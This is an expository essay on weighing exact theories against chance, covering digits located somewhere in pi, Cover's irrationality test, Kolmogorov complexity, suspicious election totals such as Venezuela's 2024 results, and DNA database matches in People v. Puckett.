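The two middle places come from searches for familiar numbers. The row 2013 first occurs in pi at place 6,276, and 123456789 first occurs at place 523,551,502. In both cases the place number has as many digits as the row. Scientific American gives a similar example, the word "bard" written as the eight digits 02011804, which first appear over 82 million places in. If pi's digits are typical, a given row of k digits starts at about one place in 10<sup>k</sup>, so its first occurrence usually has a place number about k digits long.

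Finding a date of birth in pi is therefore no evidence that the date came from pi. The nine digits of 123456789 favour the theory that they come from place 523,551,502 by a factor of a billion, but the flat weights gave that place a weight of one billionth, so the two cancel exactly. Inverse-square weights would give it less than 10^-17, which is too small for nine digits to offset.

When the weights favor early places, a row from early in pi carries a smaller penalty. After the row 141592, the Bayes factor for pi over random digits is about 500,000 with inverse-square weights and about 56,000 with slow ones. With flat weights it is about 1. A billion places should contain the row about a thousand times, so its probability is about one in a million, the same as under random digits. Someone who thought all billion places were equally likely should therefore learn almost nothing from pi's first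 six decimals about whether the digits came from pi. Hardly anyone thinks that, since people who copy out pi usually start at the beginning.

### When the digits are random

If the digits are random, the some-place theory loses in the long run, whatever the weights are. We can divide the gambler's dollar into two pots, one for her stakes on the first million places and one for her stakes on all the later places. A random sequence has probability zero of matching pi forever from any particular place, so sooner or later every one of the first million places will have failed to match, and the first pot will be empty.

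The second pot may never be empty, but with inverse-square weights it starts with only about a millionth of a dollar. By Ville's bound on fair bets, the chance that it ever grows a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand. So with probability at least 99.9%, her entire fortune eventually falls below a tenth of a cent and stays there. Moving the division out to a billion places, a trillion or more makes both this limit and the risk of exceeding it as small as we like. The Bayes factor therefore tends to zero with probability one.

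The argument works for any list of exactly specified sequences that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on and given weights that sum to 1, so pi doesn't have to be normal. The bettor's average fortune stays at $1 throughout, but nearly all of that average comes from rare lucky runs.

We can estimate how fast the Bayes factor falls by treating pi's digits as typical. After k random digits, a place has one chance in 10<sup>k</sup> of still matching. Usually none of the places well below 10<sup>k</sup> match, so they lose all their weight. Beyond 10<sup>k</sup> there are infinitely many matches, spaced about 10<sup>k</sup> apart, and they keep about one part in 10<sup>k</sup> of the weight there. Multiplying this remaining weight by 10<sup>k</sup> gives the Bayes factor, which is therefore roughly the prior weight on places beyond 10<sup>k</sup>.

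| Random digits read | Flat weights | Inverse-square weights | Slow weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 | about 1/1,000 | about 1/4 |
| 6 | about 1 | about 1/1,000,000 | about 1/7 |
| 9 | usually 0, 1 or 2 | about 1/10<sup>9</sup> | about 1/10 |
| 12 | 0, with 99.9% probability | about 1/10<sup>12</sup> | about 1/13 |
| 100 | 0 | about 1/10<sup>100</sup> | about 1/101 |

The rule is only good for orders of magnitude. For the row 2013 and inverse-square weights, it gives 1 to 10,000, while a calculation using place 6,276 and an average allowance for later matches gives about 1 to 2,400. The shape of the decline is more important. With flat weights, the theory is unaffected for about nine digits and then strictly refuted. With inverse-square weights, it is refuted in practice as quickly as the theory of random digits is when the digits really are pi's from a stated place. With slow weights,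 it declines so gradually that a person who started at even odds would need almost a million random digits to bring its probability down to one in a million.

A stubborn believer could always choose weights that fall off more slowly, because no set of weights is the slowest possible. She can postpone the refutation as long as she likes, but she can't prevent it if the weights sum to 1. Slow weights are also a reasonable choice for someone who seriously thinks that the digits may come from very far out, because the penalty for place 10<sup>100</sup> is 105 digits, compared with 200 under inverse-square weights. If she is wrong, though, the refutation will be slow.

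To escape the evidence altogether, the believer would need to make every place in pi equally likely. If she spreads her weight evenly over the first 10<sup>100</sup> places, the Bayes factor stays close to 1 for most of the first hundred digits. Spreading the weight over more places keeps the factor near 1 for longer. In the limit the factor never moves, because a normal pi then gives every row of k digits a probability of 10<sup>-k</sup>, exactly as the random-digits theory does.

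Computing power sets another limit, because we can't get better predictions from places too remote to compute than from random digits. Someone who can consult only the 314 trillion known decimals, and who uses the slow weights, puts about 6.6% of her weight on places beyond them, so her Bayes factor will never fall below about 1 to 15, however many random digits she reads. With inverse-square weights, only about 3 parts in 10<sup>15</sup> of the weight is on those places, so the limit makes no practical difference.

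### What the surviving places predict

If pi is normal, infinitely many places still match the data after every row, and the believer can use them to predict the next digit. After 2013, with inverse-square weights, place 6,276 has about 60% of the remaining weight because the later matches are so much further out. She should therefore bet heavily on whichever digit follows 2013 there. If the digits are random, that bet wins one time in ten. When it loses, she moves to the next matching place, which will typically have a five-digit number, and bets on the digit that follows there, again with a one-in-ten chance of winning.

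Slow weights make her more cautious. Most of the remaining weight then lies on a great many distant places, whose next digits are spread almost evenly from 0 to 9. Her forecasts nearly match those of the random-digits theory, so she bets little and loses money slowly.

If the digits do start at place 6,276, the weight soon shifts to that place. With slow weights and an average allowance for the other places, it has about a fifth of the remaining weight after four digits, about three quarters after five and about 97% after six. From then on she predicts each digit with near certainty and is right. This happens at about the point in the first table where the digits have made up for the place's small starting weight. Before that, her many exact forecasts contradicted one another, and together they predicted no better than a die.

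### The frequentist side

Neyman and Pearson's best-fit criterion fails for the theory that the digits come from some unstated place in pi. If pi contains every finite row of digits, some place in it fits any data perfectly. The criterion would then favour pi over random digits by a factor of 10<sup>k</sup> for every row of k digits, and a tester who relied on it would always reject the random-digits theory, even when it was true.

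The test in the other direction fails as well. When the tested theory has many versions, the p-value is usually defined as the largest that any version gives. Whatever row is observed, at least one version of the some-place theory gives it probability 1, so the p-value is always 1. The tester therefore never rejects the theory, and in the strict frequentist sense no finite data count against it.

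A frequentist can still test random digits fairly by deciding in advance how many matching digits to require at each place. With slow weights and a total false-alarm rate of 5%, she would require three digits for the first place, seven for place 6,276 and thirteen for place 523,551,502. Each requirement is the number of digits the first table gives for that place, plus 1.3 digits for the 5% level, rounded up. The chances of a false match then add up to at most 5% over the infinitely many places. She can treat the weights as shares of the allowed error rate rather than as anyone's degrees of belief, and they add the same number of digits either way.

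### Cover's theorem

This budget works for more than pi. The information theorist Thomas Cover, in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable* (1973), asked whether tossing a coin can show that its probability of heads is a fraction, such as 1/2 or 3/7, or an irrational number. There are infinitely many fractions, and each is an exact theory. The question seems hard to answer because the observed share of heads is always a fraction, and every margin of error around it contains infinitely many fractions and infinitely many irrational numbers.

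Cover nevertheless found a procedure that, with probability one, makes only finitely many wrong decisions. It works in four steps:

1. List all the fractions in a fixed order, with small denominators first.
2. At chosen times, put a margin of error around the observed share of heads. The margin shrinks as the tosses accumulate, but slowly enough that from some point on it always contains the true probability.
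3. Find the earliest fraction on the list that lies inside the margin.
4. If that fraction is among the first k on the list, decide that it is the true probability. Otherwise decide that the probability is irrational. The limit k rises from one review to the next.

If the true probability is the fraction 3/7, only finitely many fractions come before it on the list. Eventually the shrinking margin excludes them all and k passes the position of 3/7, and from then on the decision is right. If the true probability is irrational, the search has to go further and further down the list to find a fraction within the margin. The procedure lets k grow slowly and spaces the reviews widely so that k stays too small to reach those fractions. For example, it works to hold the tenth review after somewhat more than 10,000 tosses and consider only the first ten fractions. Reviewing after every toss could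 produce infinitely many mistakes.

There are exceptions, but they form a set of irrational numbers with total length zero on the number line. Fractions approximate these numbers unusually closely, so simple fractions continue to look correct.

Cover also gave a version for a number revealed one decimal digit at a time, in which the limit k after n digits is 9<sup>n</sup>. He tried it on pi divided by ten, 0.314159…. After five digits, the earliest fraction that fits is 71/226, which is the old approximation 355/113 divided by ten. It falls well within the limit of 59,049, so the procedure wrongly classifies the number as a fraction. After nine digits, the earliest fraction that fits is 51,464/163,815, about 13 billion places down the list. The limit is only 387 million, so the procedure now classifies the number as irrational. For 1/7, Cover thought that a sensible choice of limits would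 give the right answer after two digits.

OpenAI's result on the irrationality exponent shows that this procedure settles down on pi. With exponent 2, a fraction that agrees with a tenth of pi for n digits must, for large n, have a denominator of nearly 10<sup>n/2</sup> or more. Its position on the list is about half the square of the denominator, so it is nearly 10<sup>n</sup> or more, which exceeds 9<sup>n</sup> for all large enough n. The best earlier bounds on the exponent were above 7, too weak for this step, so until 2026 nobody could rule out that pi was an exception.

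The same method decides between random digits and pi from some place. After k digits, it searches pi's first 9<sup>k</sup> places for that row of digits. It chooses pi from the earliest match, or random digits if there is no match. If the digits are random, the chance of a match after k digits is at most 0.9<sup>k</sup>. These chances add up to 9 over all k, so on average the method makes at most nine wrong decisions in the whole infinite run. If the digits do start at some place in pi, the search eventually reaches that place, and all earlier places eventually stop matching.

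The early decisions are poor. After the digits 2013, the search covers 6,561 places and finds them at place 6,276, so the decision is for pi. After 123456789, it covers 387,420,489 places, but those digits first occur later in pi, so the decision is for random digits. Searching only 5<sup>k</sup> places after k digits would reduce the wrong decisions on random digits to at most one on average, but it would raise the number of digits needed to recognise place 10<sup>100</sup> from 105 to 144.

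Cover stressed that nobody using his procedure ever learns which mistake was the last, however many right decisions follow it. He thought this came from the problem rather than from a flaw in the test. It is a consequence of allowing infinitely many exact theories. The tester can be sure she will end up right about where the digits come from, but she can't say when.

The statistician David Blackwell suggested a Bayesian proof when he heard of the result. It divides some of the prior probability among the fractions and spreads the rest smoothly over all possible values. A theorem of Joseph Doob's then implies that the posterior probability of the right answer tends to 1, with probability one. Cover thought the proof elegant but preferred his own, partly because the Bayesian version hides the idea that an explanation must be simple relative to the precision of the data.

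Cover applied that idea to physics. In 1971 Armand Wyler had proposed a formula, built from powers of pi, for the fine-structure constant, the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. It agreed with experiment to one part in a million. Cover argued that this would be impressive only if the formula came much earlier than millionth on a list of formulas that physicists might have written down without knowing the answer, and he doubted that it did. The arithmetic is the same as for 2013 and place 6,276, with formulas instead of starting places. Later measurements disagreed with Wyler's formula, which gives 137.03608 for the inverse of the constant, while the measured value is 137.035999.

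### "Infinitely many theories always fit"

Followers of Popper have raised a more general objection to Bayesianism in online arguments. They say that infinitely many theories fit any evidence perfectly, and that evidence raising the probability of one of these theories must raise the others in the same proportion, so their order never changes. On this view, a Bayesian who prefers one of them is acting on opinions she built into her prior, though she calls it learning. One critic added that if infinitely many theories shared the probability, each would start with an infinitesimal amount and could never gain much.

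The point about infinitesimals is wrong, because weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on are ordinary numbers, and the infinite series sums to 1. Having infinitely many surviving versions doesn't help a theory either, because the Bayes factor depends on their total weight. After twelve random digits, presumably infinitely many places in pi still fit. With inverse-square weights, their total weight is around 10<sup>-24</sup>, a trillion times less than the probability that random digits give the same twelve digits.

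The point about order is right, but it is less damaging for places in pi than it sounds. Two places that have both matched the data so far do keep their relative odds, but they can't both match forever. If pi's digits were the same from two different places onward, they would repeat in a cycle and pi would be a fraction. So any two places eventually differ at some digit, and the data will refute at least one of them there. At any given time, though, some pairs of places will still both match the data.

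The objection is harder to answer for theories designed to agree with everything seen so far. One such theory is that the machine prints pi for a million digits and then only sevens. Half a million correct digits would fit this theory as well as they fit plain pi. There are endless others like it, and only the prior separates them from plain pi. Bayesians usually answer that more complicated theories should start with less weight. The critics call this foundation arbitrary, and Bayesians have replied that every method has to start from something.

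Popperians deny that last claim. They think a theory is a guess that needs no foundation, and that people are entitled to act on the guess that has survived criticism so far. But "pi, then sevens" has survived the same tests as "pi", so a Popperian has to criticise it for something other than its record, most naturally for adding a change at the millionth digit that explains nothing. That is a good criticism, and it is close to what the Bayesian means by giving the theory less weight. The Popperian is right, however, that Bayes's theorem doesn't supply the weights, and that the two sides really disagree about whether to put a number on such a criticism.

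Popper warned against saving a theory from refutation by adjusting it after the fact. Someone who believes the digits come from some unstated place in pi does this when she picks a new place after each wrong digit, and her adjustments can be measured. If the digits are random, she has to move about nine times in every ten digits. Each new digit makes the position number of the first place that fits all the digits so far about one digit longer, on average, so she adds about one digit to her theory for each digit it explains. After a hundred digits, the position number has about a hundred digits, and her predictions of the next digit are still right one time in ten.

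## A pattern noticed after the fact: election returns that follow pi

Often nobody thinks of the exact theory until the data are in. The computer scientist Leonid Levin invented an example, which Gács (2021) retells in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. A country's ruling party wins between 99.0% and 99.9% of the vote in 30 consecutive elections. In every second election, the digit after the decimal point is the digit of pi whose position matches the election's number. If the 3 counts as pi's first digit, the party gets 99.1% in the second election, 99.1% in the fourth, 99.9% in the sixth and 99.6% in the eighth. The digits in the odd-numbered elections follow no pattern.

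Most people would conclude that somebody was making up the results, but it is hard to say why. If the elections were fair, every row of 30 such digits would have a probability of about 10<sup>-30</sup>, so the improbability of this one proves nothing. The government also never promised any particular row. But it can't consistently refuse a bet at the odds its own claim implies. A dollar bet beforehand on the digits of pi in all fifteen even-numbered elections would have paid 10<sup>15</sup> dollars, or 10<sup>n/2</sup> for n elections.

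### The bet nobody would have placed

Nobody would have placed that bet in advance, because it required thinking of pi and also leaving out every other election. If we let a gambler choose her bet after the results are in, she can always choose one that would have paid 10<sup>30</sup> dollars, so we would find every government guilty. If we count only the bets that people actually placed, we have no case against this government, even if it cheated.

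Borel used the angle between two stars to show why it is hard to judge a pattern noticed after the fact. Nobody finds it strange that the angle is exactly 13°42′51.7″, because nobody would have asked about that value before measuring it. Someone might have asked about 60°, the angle of an equilateral triangle, but Borel warned that a great many things can look remarkable once we have seen them. *Randomness Tests: Theory and Practice* (Shen, 2020) turns this warning into a bound. If N possible events are at least as remarkable as the observed one, and each has a probability of at most ε, the chance that at least one of them happens is at most Nε, but it is hard to count the events that belong in N.

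Andrei Kolmogorov's answer, in the 1960s, was to count descriptions. A pattern is simple if it has a short description, and few descriptions are short. If descriptions are written as strings of 0s and 1s, fewer than 2<sup>80</sup> of them are shorter than 80 bits. There are 10<sup>30</sup> rows of thirty digits, so at most one row in about 800,000 has a description that short. Laplace had already assumed that regular arrangements are rare, but without defining "regular".

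Since there are few simple patterns, the gambler can bet on all of them in advance. She puts 2<sup>-L</sup> dollars on a pattern whose description is L bits long, so each extra bit halves the stake. If no description is the beginning of another, as with telephone numbers, the stakes add up to at most $1. The gambler who divided her dollar among the places in pi did the same thing.

The gambler can build a rough version from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which holds about 400,000 sequences that somebody thought worth recording, including pi's digits. She compares each sequence with the elections in 16 ways, such as every election, even ones only, odd ones only and backwards, and splits her dollar equally among the resulting 6.4 million bets. The bet on pi in the even elections turns its share into about $156 million, so she ends with at least that much even if all the others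 lose. If the elections were fair, the chance of her ending with that much would be at most 1 in 156 million.

### The shortest program

We can generalize this idea by replacing the encyclopedia with computer programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, and so do the first million digits of pi, because a short program can print each. Most strings cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

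The length depends on the machine that runs the program. A universal machine can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff independently proved that switching from one universal machine to another changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the translating program. This change is negligible for a string of a billion digits, but it can account for all of a short string's complexity. Gács notes that for any single string there is a universal machine on which its complexity is zero.

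Complexity is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could work out the complexity of any string. A second program could then run it on all strings in order and print the first string whose complexity is over a million bits. The second program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of under a million bits can print. So the first program can't exist.

We can still run all the short programs for longer and longer and see what they print. Each program that prints the string puts an upper limit on the string's complexity, and the limit falls whenever a shorter one succeeds. Because nobody can tell whether the limit will fall again, we may discover a pattern in a row but can never prove that there is none.

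### Thirty elections in bits

The *randomness deficiency* of a string measures how much shorter its best description is than the tested theory would lead us to expect:

deficiency = −log<sub>2</sub> P(x) − K(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of the string x under the tested theory. The first term is 30 × log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 99.7 bits, for any string of 30 fair digits. The next table uses the encyclopedia as the description language, so the length of the description replaces K(x).

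| Part of the calculation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Thirty digits on the random-digits theory | 99.7 |
| The fifteen digits in odd elections, copied out | 49.8 |
| The rule "pi in even elections", one of 6.4 million | 22.6 |
| Total description | 72.4 |
| Deficiency | 27.2 |

Two to the power 27.2 is about 156 million, the amount the gambler won earlier. Gács proves in general that a bet paying 2 to the power of the deficiency is at best fair to the gambler. A random row therefore has a deficiency of 20 bits or more at most about once in a million. The bet can be offered without mentioning pi, which answers the complaint that the theory came too late.

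The 22.6 bits are enough only if the machine has a word for pi. Otherwise, the description must include a program that computes it. Using pi's fifteen digits saves 49.8 bits, about six characters of ordinary text. A program of 50 characters, or 400 bits, would shorten the description only after about 240 elections. On a machine without a word for pi, the shortest description of the 30 returns lists them in full, so nothing about them is suspicious.

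So Gács can prove that the returns become suspicious if they go on long enough, but thirty elections are enough only for someone who already counts pi as a single idea. That seems reasonable, since nearly everyone who went to school knows pi and a bored official might well use it. But it is a judgment about people, like Laplace's about the word "Constantinople", rather than a mathematical result. Shen thinks a standard for such tests would need a fixed description language suited to each field, and says nobody has seriously tried to build one.

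Description length also sets a penalty for the odd theory that Calude and Svozil had in mind, that a row consists of pi's binary digits from the "571113th billion prime number place". A place near 20 quadrillion takes about 55 bits to write out, so this theory takes at most about 55 more bits to describe than the theory that the row starts at pi's beginning. About 55 more matching digits make up the difference. The phrase may take fewer bits to describe than it seems to, because 571113 is the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13 run together.

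### A prior over all programs

To make predictions, Solomonoff gave every program a weight of 2 to the power minus its length, and defined the probability of a string as the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. This is the *universal prior*. To predict the next digit, we drop the programs whose output doesn't match the digits so far and see how the remaining weight divides among the ten possible digits.

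This gives the tester a rival theory even when she can't think of one. Gács points out that the deficiency is in effect the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between the tested theory and the universal prior. The gambler who wins against the government has evidence for "some program or other", but doesn't yet have evidence about who wrote it or whether anyone meant to cheat.

The theory that some program produced the digits is extremely flexible, and random digits don't refute it even in practice. If the digits are random, the evidence against the theory that they start somewhere in pi grows without limit, but the evidence against the universal prior never exceeds a fixed factor. This is because the prior includes programs that copy out their digits from a stored list, and together those programs make roughly the same predictions as a die.

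Gács shows this with a sequence whose even terms are the digits of pi and whose odd terms are random. Under the universal prior, the probability of pi's next digit tends to 1 at the even places, and the probability of each digit tends to 1/10 at the odd places. One program for such a sequence prints pi's digits at the even places and copies the odd ones from a list stored after it. The lists that match the past digits continue with each possible next digit in about equal numbers, so no digit is favored at the odd places. At the even places, the program prints pi's next digit whichever list it uses. If this mixed theory takes 22.6 more bits to describe than plain random digits, it becomes the more probable of the two after seven of pi's digits, which is fourteen digits in all.

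The forum discussion *Solomonoff induction on a random string* began with the worry that, given a terabyte of coin tosses, Solomonoff induction would settle on a terabyte-long program that happens to print them, and so miss the fact that they are noise. The answer was that the method never settles on one program. Each surviving program is extremely specific, but those that predict heads next have about the same total weight as those that predict tails, so the forecast approaches 50%. For a die that shows "on" five times in six, the forecast for "on" approaches 5/6. One participant devised a way of coding programs that would keep the forecasts wrong forever, but conceded that his version was probably no longer Solomonoff's method. The person who asked the question accepted the answer, with the reservation that the method will keep searching for a pattern in the noise for as long as it runs,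 since nobody can prove that there is none.

Nobody can run the method exactly. In the comments on Yudkowsky's (2021) dialogue, *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, one reader proposed running all programs up to a certain length for a limited time, but admitted that even this would take an absurd amount of computing. Another replied that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences is already a useful abridged version. I think that reply is right, because the practical use of the theory is to make people write down their list of patterns and accept a penalty for its length.

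### The Venezuelan totals

A real election raised the same problem, with round percentages instead of pi. Shortly after midnight on 29 July 2024, Venezuela's National Electoral Council announced that, with 80% of the votes counted, President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González. The Carter Center, an American organisation that sent observers, also gives the vote totals in its final report, *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025). They add up to 10,058,774.

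| Candidate | Announced votes | Announced share | That share of 10,058,774 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro | 5,150,092 | 51.2% | 5,150,092.288 |
| González | 4,445,978 | 44.2% | 4,445,978.108 |
| Others | 462,704 | 4.6% | 462,703.604 |

Each candidate's total is the whole number closest to a multiple of 0.1% of the votes cast. One vote more or less for any candidate would have broken the match.

Each tenth of a percent is about 10,059 votes here, so a genuine count would put Maduro's total on one of these special numbers about once in 10,059 elections. The same is true of González's total, so the chance that both match is about 1 in 100 million. The remaining votes then match almost automatically. Andrew Gelman reached the same figure, and when he simulated a million elections, none showed the pattern. He pointed out that how one models the voters hardly matters, because the question concerns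 only the last few digits of the totals.

Other calculations differ because they define a match differently. A column in the Chilean newspaper La Segunda, *Los numeros de maduro mas fraude que casualidad* (2024), counted all the ways to split the votes among three candidates and found a chance of 8 in a billion. Navas (2025), in *Resultados electorales y un ejercicio elemental de probabilidades*, also accepted totals rounded the wrong way, and proved that the chance is at most 3 in 100 million. The magazine Reason repeated a figure of 1 in a trillion, which is too small because it was calculated as if the third share were independent of the other two.

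CounterPunch's *CNN's Fraudulent Analysis of Fraud in the Venezuelan Presidential Election* (2024) objected that the council had merely rounded its percentages, as everybody does. Its example was the American election of 2020, where Joe Biden's published 51.31% of the total vote comes to 81,266,524 votes, 2,400 fewer than the 81,268,924 he received. But a gap of that size is normal for rounded percentages, whereas the three gaps in Venezuela are all less than half a vote.

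The calculation gives the probability of the pattern if officials counted the votes. A headline in Diario de Los Andes, *Terence Tao, ganador del Nobel de Matemáticas*, presented it as the probability that the results were authentic, which also depends on prior odds. Tao, a mathematician, had said only that the numbers would arise naturally once in 100 million times, and that manipulation was a plausible explanation while chance was not. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 10,000 for the theory that the totals came from percentages would end with odds of about 10,000 to 1 in its favour.

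Navas objects to his own calculation because he computed the probability of an event that he already suspected had happened, and he thinks it highly inappropriate to present the result as irrefutable proof of fraud. This problem is serious for weak patterns. In the 2024 Iranian election, all the vote totals were multiples of 3, which has a chance of about 1 in 243, but Gelman remarked that hundreds of other patterns would have been just as notable. Someone who checks hundreds of such patterns should expect to find one. In the Venezuelan case, the chance is still at most 1 in 100,000 after allowing for a thousand patterns.

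Round vote shares were also a known pattern before the 2024 Venezuelan election, so a gambler could have bet on them in advance. Shen describes the 2014 referendum on Crimea joining Russia, in which Sevastopol officially had 306,258 registered voters, 274,101 ballots and 262,041 votes for annexation. These counts are the whole numbers closest to a turnout of exactly 89.5% and a yes vote of exactly 95.6%. The chance of this is roughly 1 in 84,000 before any correction. Shen cites an estimate of at most 0.1% after correction, and notes that round percentages had turned up in earlier suspect elections.

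The match rules out a plain report of counted votes, but it doesn't show why the vote counts were calculated from percentages. Zambrano, who sent the figures to Gelman, suggested that someone had decided the shares first and made up the votes to match. One of Gelman's readers suggested that an official who had only the total and the rounded shares had innocently multiplied them to fill in the missing counts. Gelman agreed that this would explain the digits too. Both explanations make the pattern nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and further study of these three numbers won't show which is right.

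The printed tally sheets are better evidence than the digits for deciding whether the council made an innocent mistake or invented its totals. Opposition witnesses collected the sheets from 81.7% of polling stations, and the Carter Center, which judged them authentic, found 67.1% for González and 30.4% for Maduro. If every registered voter at the missing stations had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 50.2% to 47.8%. The council never published results by polling station. Its second announcement, on 2 August, gave shares to two decimals, and the totals no longer fell on round values, which fits a corrected mistake as well as a more careful invention. The tally sheets make an innocent mistake unlikely, and researchers now treat the election as a case of fraud, as in *Information Asymmetries and Outside Options on Election Day* (Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles, 2026).

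The same reasoning can also weaken a suspicion of fraud. In a 2022 Philippine lottery draw, the winning numbers were six multiples of 9, and 433 people had picked them. Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* lists three conditions, taken from Tao, that an alternative to chance should meet. It must be plausible in general, it must make the event much more probable than chance does, and it must still make sense given what happens later. A cheat has little reason to choose a row that hundreds of other people have bet on, so fraud doesn't make this result much more probable than chance does.

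### Six 9s in pi

Pi contains a famous pattern that nobody predicted, a row of six 9s starting at the 762nd decimal place. A given row of six digits usually takes something like a million places to appear, so this one is very early. *Pi in the Sky* (Frolop and Scott, 2016), a joke paper dated 1 April but with a serious purpose, puts the chance of it appearing this early at about 8 in 10,000.

The election example is aimed at the study of oddities in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. People have found Stephen Hawking's initials in a map of this radiation. They have also found oddities in the maps, which otherwise agree very well with the standard theory: a cold spot, an imbalance between two halves of the sky and an unexpected alignment of the broadest features. Some cosmologists had argued that at least three of these oddities are distinct,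 each with a chance of about 1 in 100, and that together they make our sky a one-in-a-million accident.

For each oddity in the sky, Frolop and Scott found a counterpart in the digits of pi. The run of six 9s matches the cold spot. The first hundred digits are unusually evenly distributed, with each digit from 0 to 9 appearing between 8 and 13 times, which they give a probability of 0.012. Of the first 164 binary digits, 61% are zeros, which they give a probability of 0.003. Multiplying the three probabilities, as the cosmologists did with theirs, gives 1 in 35 million. Frolop and Scott conclude, in mock seriousness, that whatever made the oddities in the sky also affected pi.

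They add that 2π has seven 9s in a row at about the same place, which is "even less likely to occur by chance." This is not an extra coincidence, because the digits of π around the six 9s are 49999998, and doubling that gives 99999996.

The six 9s are weak evidence when measured by description length. Six digits at 3.32 bits each make 19.9 bits. Specifying place 762 takes at least 9.6 bits, and specifying which digit repeats takes another 3.3, which leaves 7 bits, or odds of about 130 to 1. Those 7 bits must also cover the choice of a run of six rather than five or seven, and the choice of runs rather than evenness, a late first zero, or somebody's initials. Choosing from a list of 130 such oddities takes all 7 bits, and Frolop and Scott filled a paper with them.

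Anyone who suspects that a pattern in pi is real can state it and then test it on the next ten thousand digits. A pattern in the broadest features of the microwave background can't be tested on fresh data in this way, because we have only one sky to observe.

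## A named source found by searching a list: DNA databases

Police who search a DNA database fix the list of candidates before they see the result, which nobody did for the election digits. The theory that this man left the stain is sharp, because it predicts that his DNA will match. The theory that someone else left it has a version for every other person who could have been there, and in each version this man matches only by coincidence.

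### What a match means

Forensic laboratories usually compare DNA by measuring its length at only a few places, called *loci*, where the length varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one copy of each locus from each parent, so each locus gives two measurements. Two DNA profiles match if their measurements agree at every locus.

People often share a result at one locus, but results at different loci are nearly independent, so analysts multiply their frequencies. If one person in sixteen shares a given result at each of five loci, about one in a million shares all five. This figure is the *random match probability*, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random from the population has the profile. American laboratories have used a set of 20 loci since 2017, according to Pawitan (2021), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*. Random match probabilities for the full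 set can be far below one in a billion.

If the suspect left the stain, his profile is certain to match it. If a stranger left it, the probability that the suspect's profile matches is the random match probability. If that is 1 in 1.1 million, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 million in favor of the suspect having left the stain. People often take this to mean that the odds are 1.1 million to 1 that he left it, which would be right only if the prior odds were even. Lawyers and statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

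A mismatch refutes the theory that this man left the stain, provided the laboratory made no error. The calculations below ignore errors, but in practice errors limit how strongly a match can count as evidence. If a laboratory falsely reports a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons between different people, a match it reports can't have a likelihood ratio above 100,000, however rare the profile is.

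### People v. Puckett

Someone murdered Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, in San Francisco in 1972. In 2003 an analyst tested sperm kept from the autopsy. The sample had degraded, and she got useful results at only five and a half loci. A search of the 338,711 profiles in California's database of convicted felons found one match, John Puckett. Ayres gives these figures in *The rule of probabilities* and describes what the jury heard.

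The prosecution told the jurors that a random white American had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. They also heard that Puckett had been convicted of three sexual assaults in the 1970s. Nobody told them that police had found him by searching a database, or how large it was. They deliberated for three days and convicted him of first-degree murder on 21 February 2008. He died in July 2010, while his appeal was pending.

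Prosecutors have a reason not to mention the database search at trial. The database consists of offenders, so mentioning it reveals that the defendant has a record. An archived training page from the National Institute of Justice warns that this could lead to a mistrial. In Puckett's trial, the jury learned about his record anyway.

Multiplying 338,711 by 1 in 1.1 million gives 0.31, the source of the "one in three" that made the case famous. Joe Deluca, one of the jurors, heard about this figure after the trial and said that of course it would have changed things. Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* calls it the chance of an erroneous match. More exactly, 0.31 is the number of chance matches to expect from such a search if the murderer isn't in the database. The probability of getting at least one is 26.5%, and neither number is the probability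 that Puckett was innocent.

### Should the search weaken the match?

Two committees of the US National Research Council thought that a search should reduce the weight of a match. In 1992 the first proposed using the match only to find a suspect. The laboratory would then test him at different loci, and the jury would hear only those results. In *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of its 1996 National Academies report, the second committee worried that small samples would leave too few loci for a second test. It recommended multiplying the random match probability by the number of people in the database.

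The 1996 committee compared a search to tossing coins. If someone tosses 20 coins once and they all come up heads, which has a chance of about one in a million, we suspect the coins are biased. If she repeats the experiment millions of times, we expect to see 20 heads at some point, so we learn little when it happens. Pawitan makes the same point with a card trick. It is impressive if a magician sets a card aside before you name one and the two match, but anyone can find the card you named by looking through the deck.

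The statistician Anders Stockmarr reached a similar result in 1999. He objected that nobody has a theory about the matching person until the search finds him, so the theory that he left the stain depends on the data that are supposed to support it. Stockmarr proposed instead the theory that someone in the database left the stain, which could have been stated before the search. The likelihood ratio for that theory is 1 divided by the expected number of chance matches. For Puckett this is 1/0.31, or about 3.25, instead of 1.1 million.

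Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, argued that a search slightly strengthens the evidence. They imagined a database containing everyone on earth. If exactly one person matches, that person must have left the stain. But the search was bound to find a match, so by the committee's reasoning the match would be worthless.

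Balding and Donnelly also considered a suspect whom police find in some other way and who then matches. If the police search the database and find no other match, the committee's reasoning would greatly weaken the case against him. A defence lawyer would therefore insist on a search, even if it was likely to show only that nobody else matches. Balding and Donnelly thought the committee should have focused on the defendant: "The individuals in the database are not collectively on trial."

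The match is stronger evidence after a search because the search excludes other people. Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni (2012), in *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings*, use the example of an island with three inhabitants. Before any testing, each is equally likely to have left a stain, whose DNA profile occurs in 1% of people. If one islander matches and the other two aren't tested, the probability that he left the stain is 98.0%. If one of the others is also tested and doesn't match, the probability rises to 99.0%.

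As with the trick deck of aces, the prior odds that the coins are two-headed are tiny. One all-heads set in a million rounds still multiplies the odds for those coins by about a million. The dispute is about whether the search should reduce this likelihood ratio or whether the low prior odds already account for the search.

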